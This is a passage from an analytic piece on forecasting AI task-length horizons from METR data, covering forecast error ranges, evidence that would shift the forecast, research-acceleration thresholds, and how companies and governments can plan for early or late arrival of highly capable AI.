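| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | February 2026 | 3.3 hours | 8 hours | about 12 hours |

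The slower rate did better in the first test and the faster one in the second. The largest error was a factor of 3.6, or more than seven months at four months per doubling. Two tests are very few, and they were too easy because they used values that METR calculated later. A strict hindcast would use only what METR had published at the start of each forecast.

The range should widen the further ahead the forecast goes. If the doubling time could be anywhere from three to seven months, a 167-hour horizon is 10 to 24 months away, and a 2,000-hour horizon is 21 to 49 months away. Farmer and Lafond's random-walk formula implies that an error in the growth rate matters most once the forecast covers a longer period than the past data. The 2,000-hour forecast already does if the data start in 2024.

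Finally, the forecaster should state in advance what evidence would change the forecast. The horizon itself is slow to reveal a break. In May 2027, three months after the break in the example, the horizon would be 99 hours with slower growth, 128 hours without a break and 215 hours with faster growth. METR's error ranges are wider than these differences. By November 2027, the three values would be about 170, 360 and 1,700 hours. These are easier to tell apart, but with faster growth the year-long horizon would be almost reached by then.

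Other observations could come sooner:

| Observation | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|
| AI companies cut their spending plans for 2028 | More weight on a slowdown, beginning when the cancelled data centres would have opened |
| A controlled experiment finds that AI makes researchers several times as productive | More weight on an acceleration |
| Growth in research compute slows, but models keep improving as fast as before | Less trust in models that make progress proportional to compute |
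| Horizons on METR's tasks keep rising, but success on real research tasks stalls | The same dates for METR's tasks, later dates for useful work |

Sarma and colleagues recommend reassessing long timelines if AI systems complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or if they largely automate more than half of AI research. In the worked forecast, the horizon passes 80 hours, or two working weeks, in February 2027 even if the trend doesn't break. Crossing a threshold like that may be a good reason to act on a plan, but it isn't evidence that the trend has changed.

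A trigger also has to allow for measurement error. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes a threshold that Anthropic set for itself, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. METR estimated the company's overall pace at 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, a range too wide to show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Zvi quotes Cotra as saying that it looked as if the company had. A company that wants to act in time could set a lower trigger, or act once the probability that it has crossed the original threshold reaches, say, 20%.

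### Planning for early and late arrival

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thinks people should prepare both for superintelligence in 2027 and for a later arrival. He rejects plans that need more time than the early scenario allows and plans with no fallback if the crucial events don't happen in 2027.

Planners can often decide without settling on one date. Suppose that in May 2026 a company wants to protect its models against theft before horizons reach 2,000 hours, and the work takes 18 months. The company can wait ten months before starting if it plans for the median date of September 2028, but it has to start immediately if it plans for the fast scenario.

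Starting immediately is worthwhile if the chance of the fast scenario, multiplied by the cost of being late, is greater than the extra cost of starting early. Being late has to cost more than 8 times that extra cost if the chance is 12.5%, or more than 3.7 times if it is 27%. A company that thinks a theft would cost ten times as much as starting early should start immediately in either case, so it doesn't need to decide whether the trend began in 2019 or 2024.

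Not every decision needs to come this early. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments invest in innovation continuously, whatever they believe about timelines, and adjust workforce policy as job losses or productivity gains appear. They would base safety and security measures on what AI systems can do, which works if a measure can be ready between the first warning and the danger. Planners have to start on slower measures before the evidence is clear.

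Sarma's team also recommends forecasts that depend on what people decide. An overall probability of early arrival doesn't show a government what a limit on new data centres would change. The input models are more useful for this purpose than a straight line, even if the line predicts next year's horizon better.

Preparing for late arrival mostly means keeping some resources in reserve. A safety organisation that spends its whole budget by the end of 2027 would have nothing left in the slow scenario, where year-long horizons arrive in 2030. It could instead spend heavily on work that must be finished early and keep enough money to operate until 2030. A government could set a review date for emergency rules, then extend them if progress is slower than expected or tighten them if it is faster.
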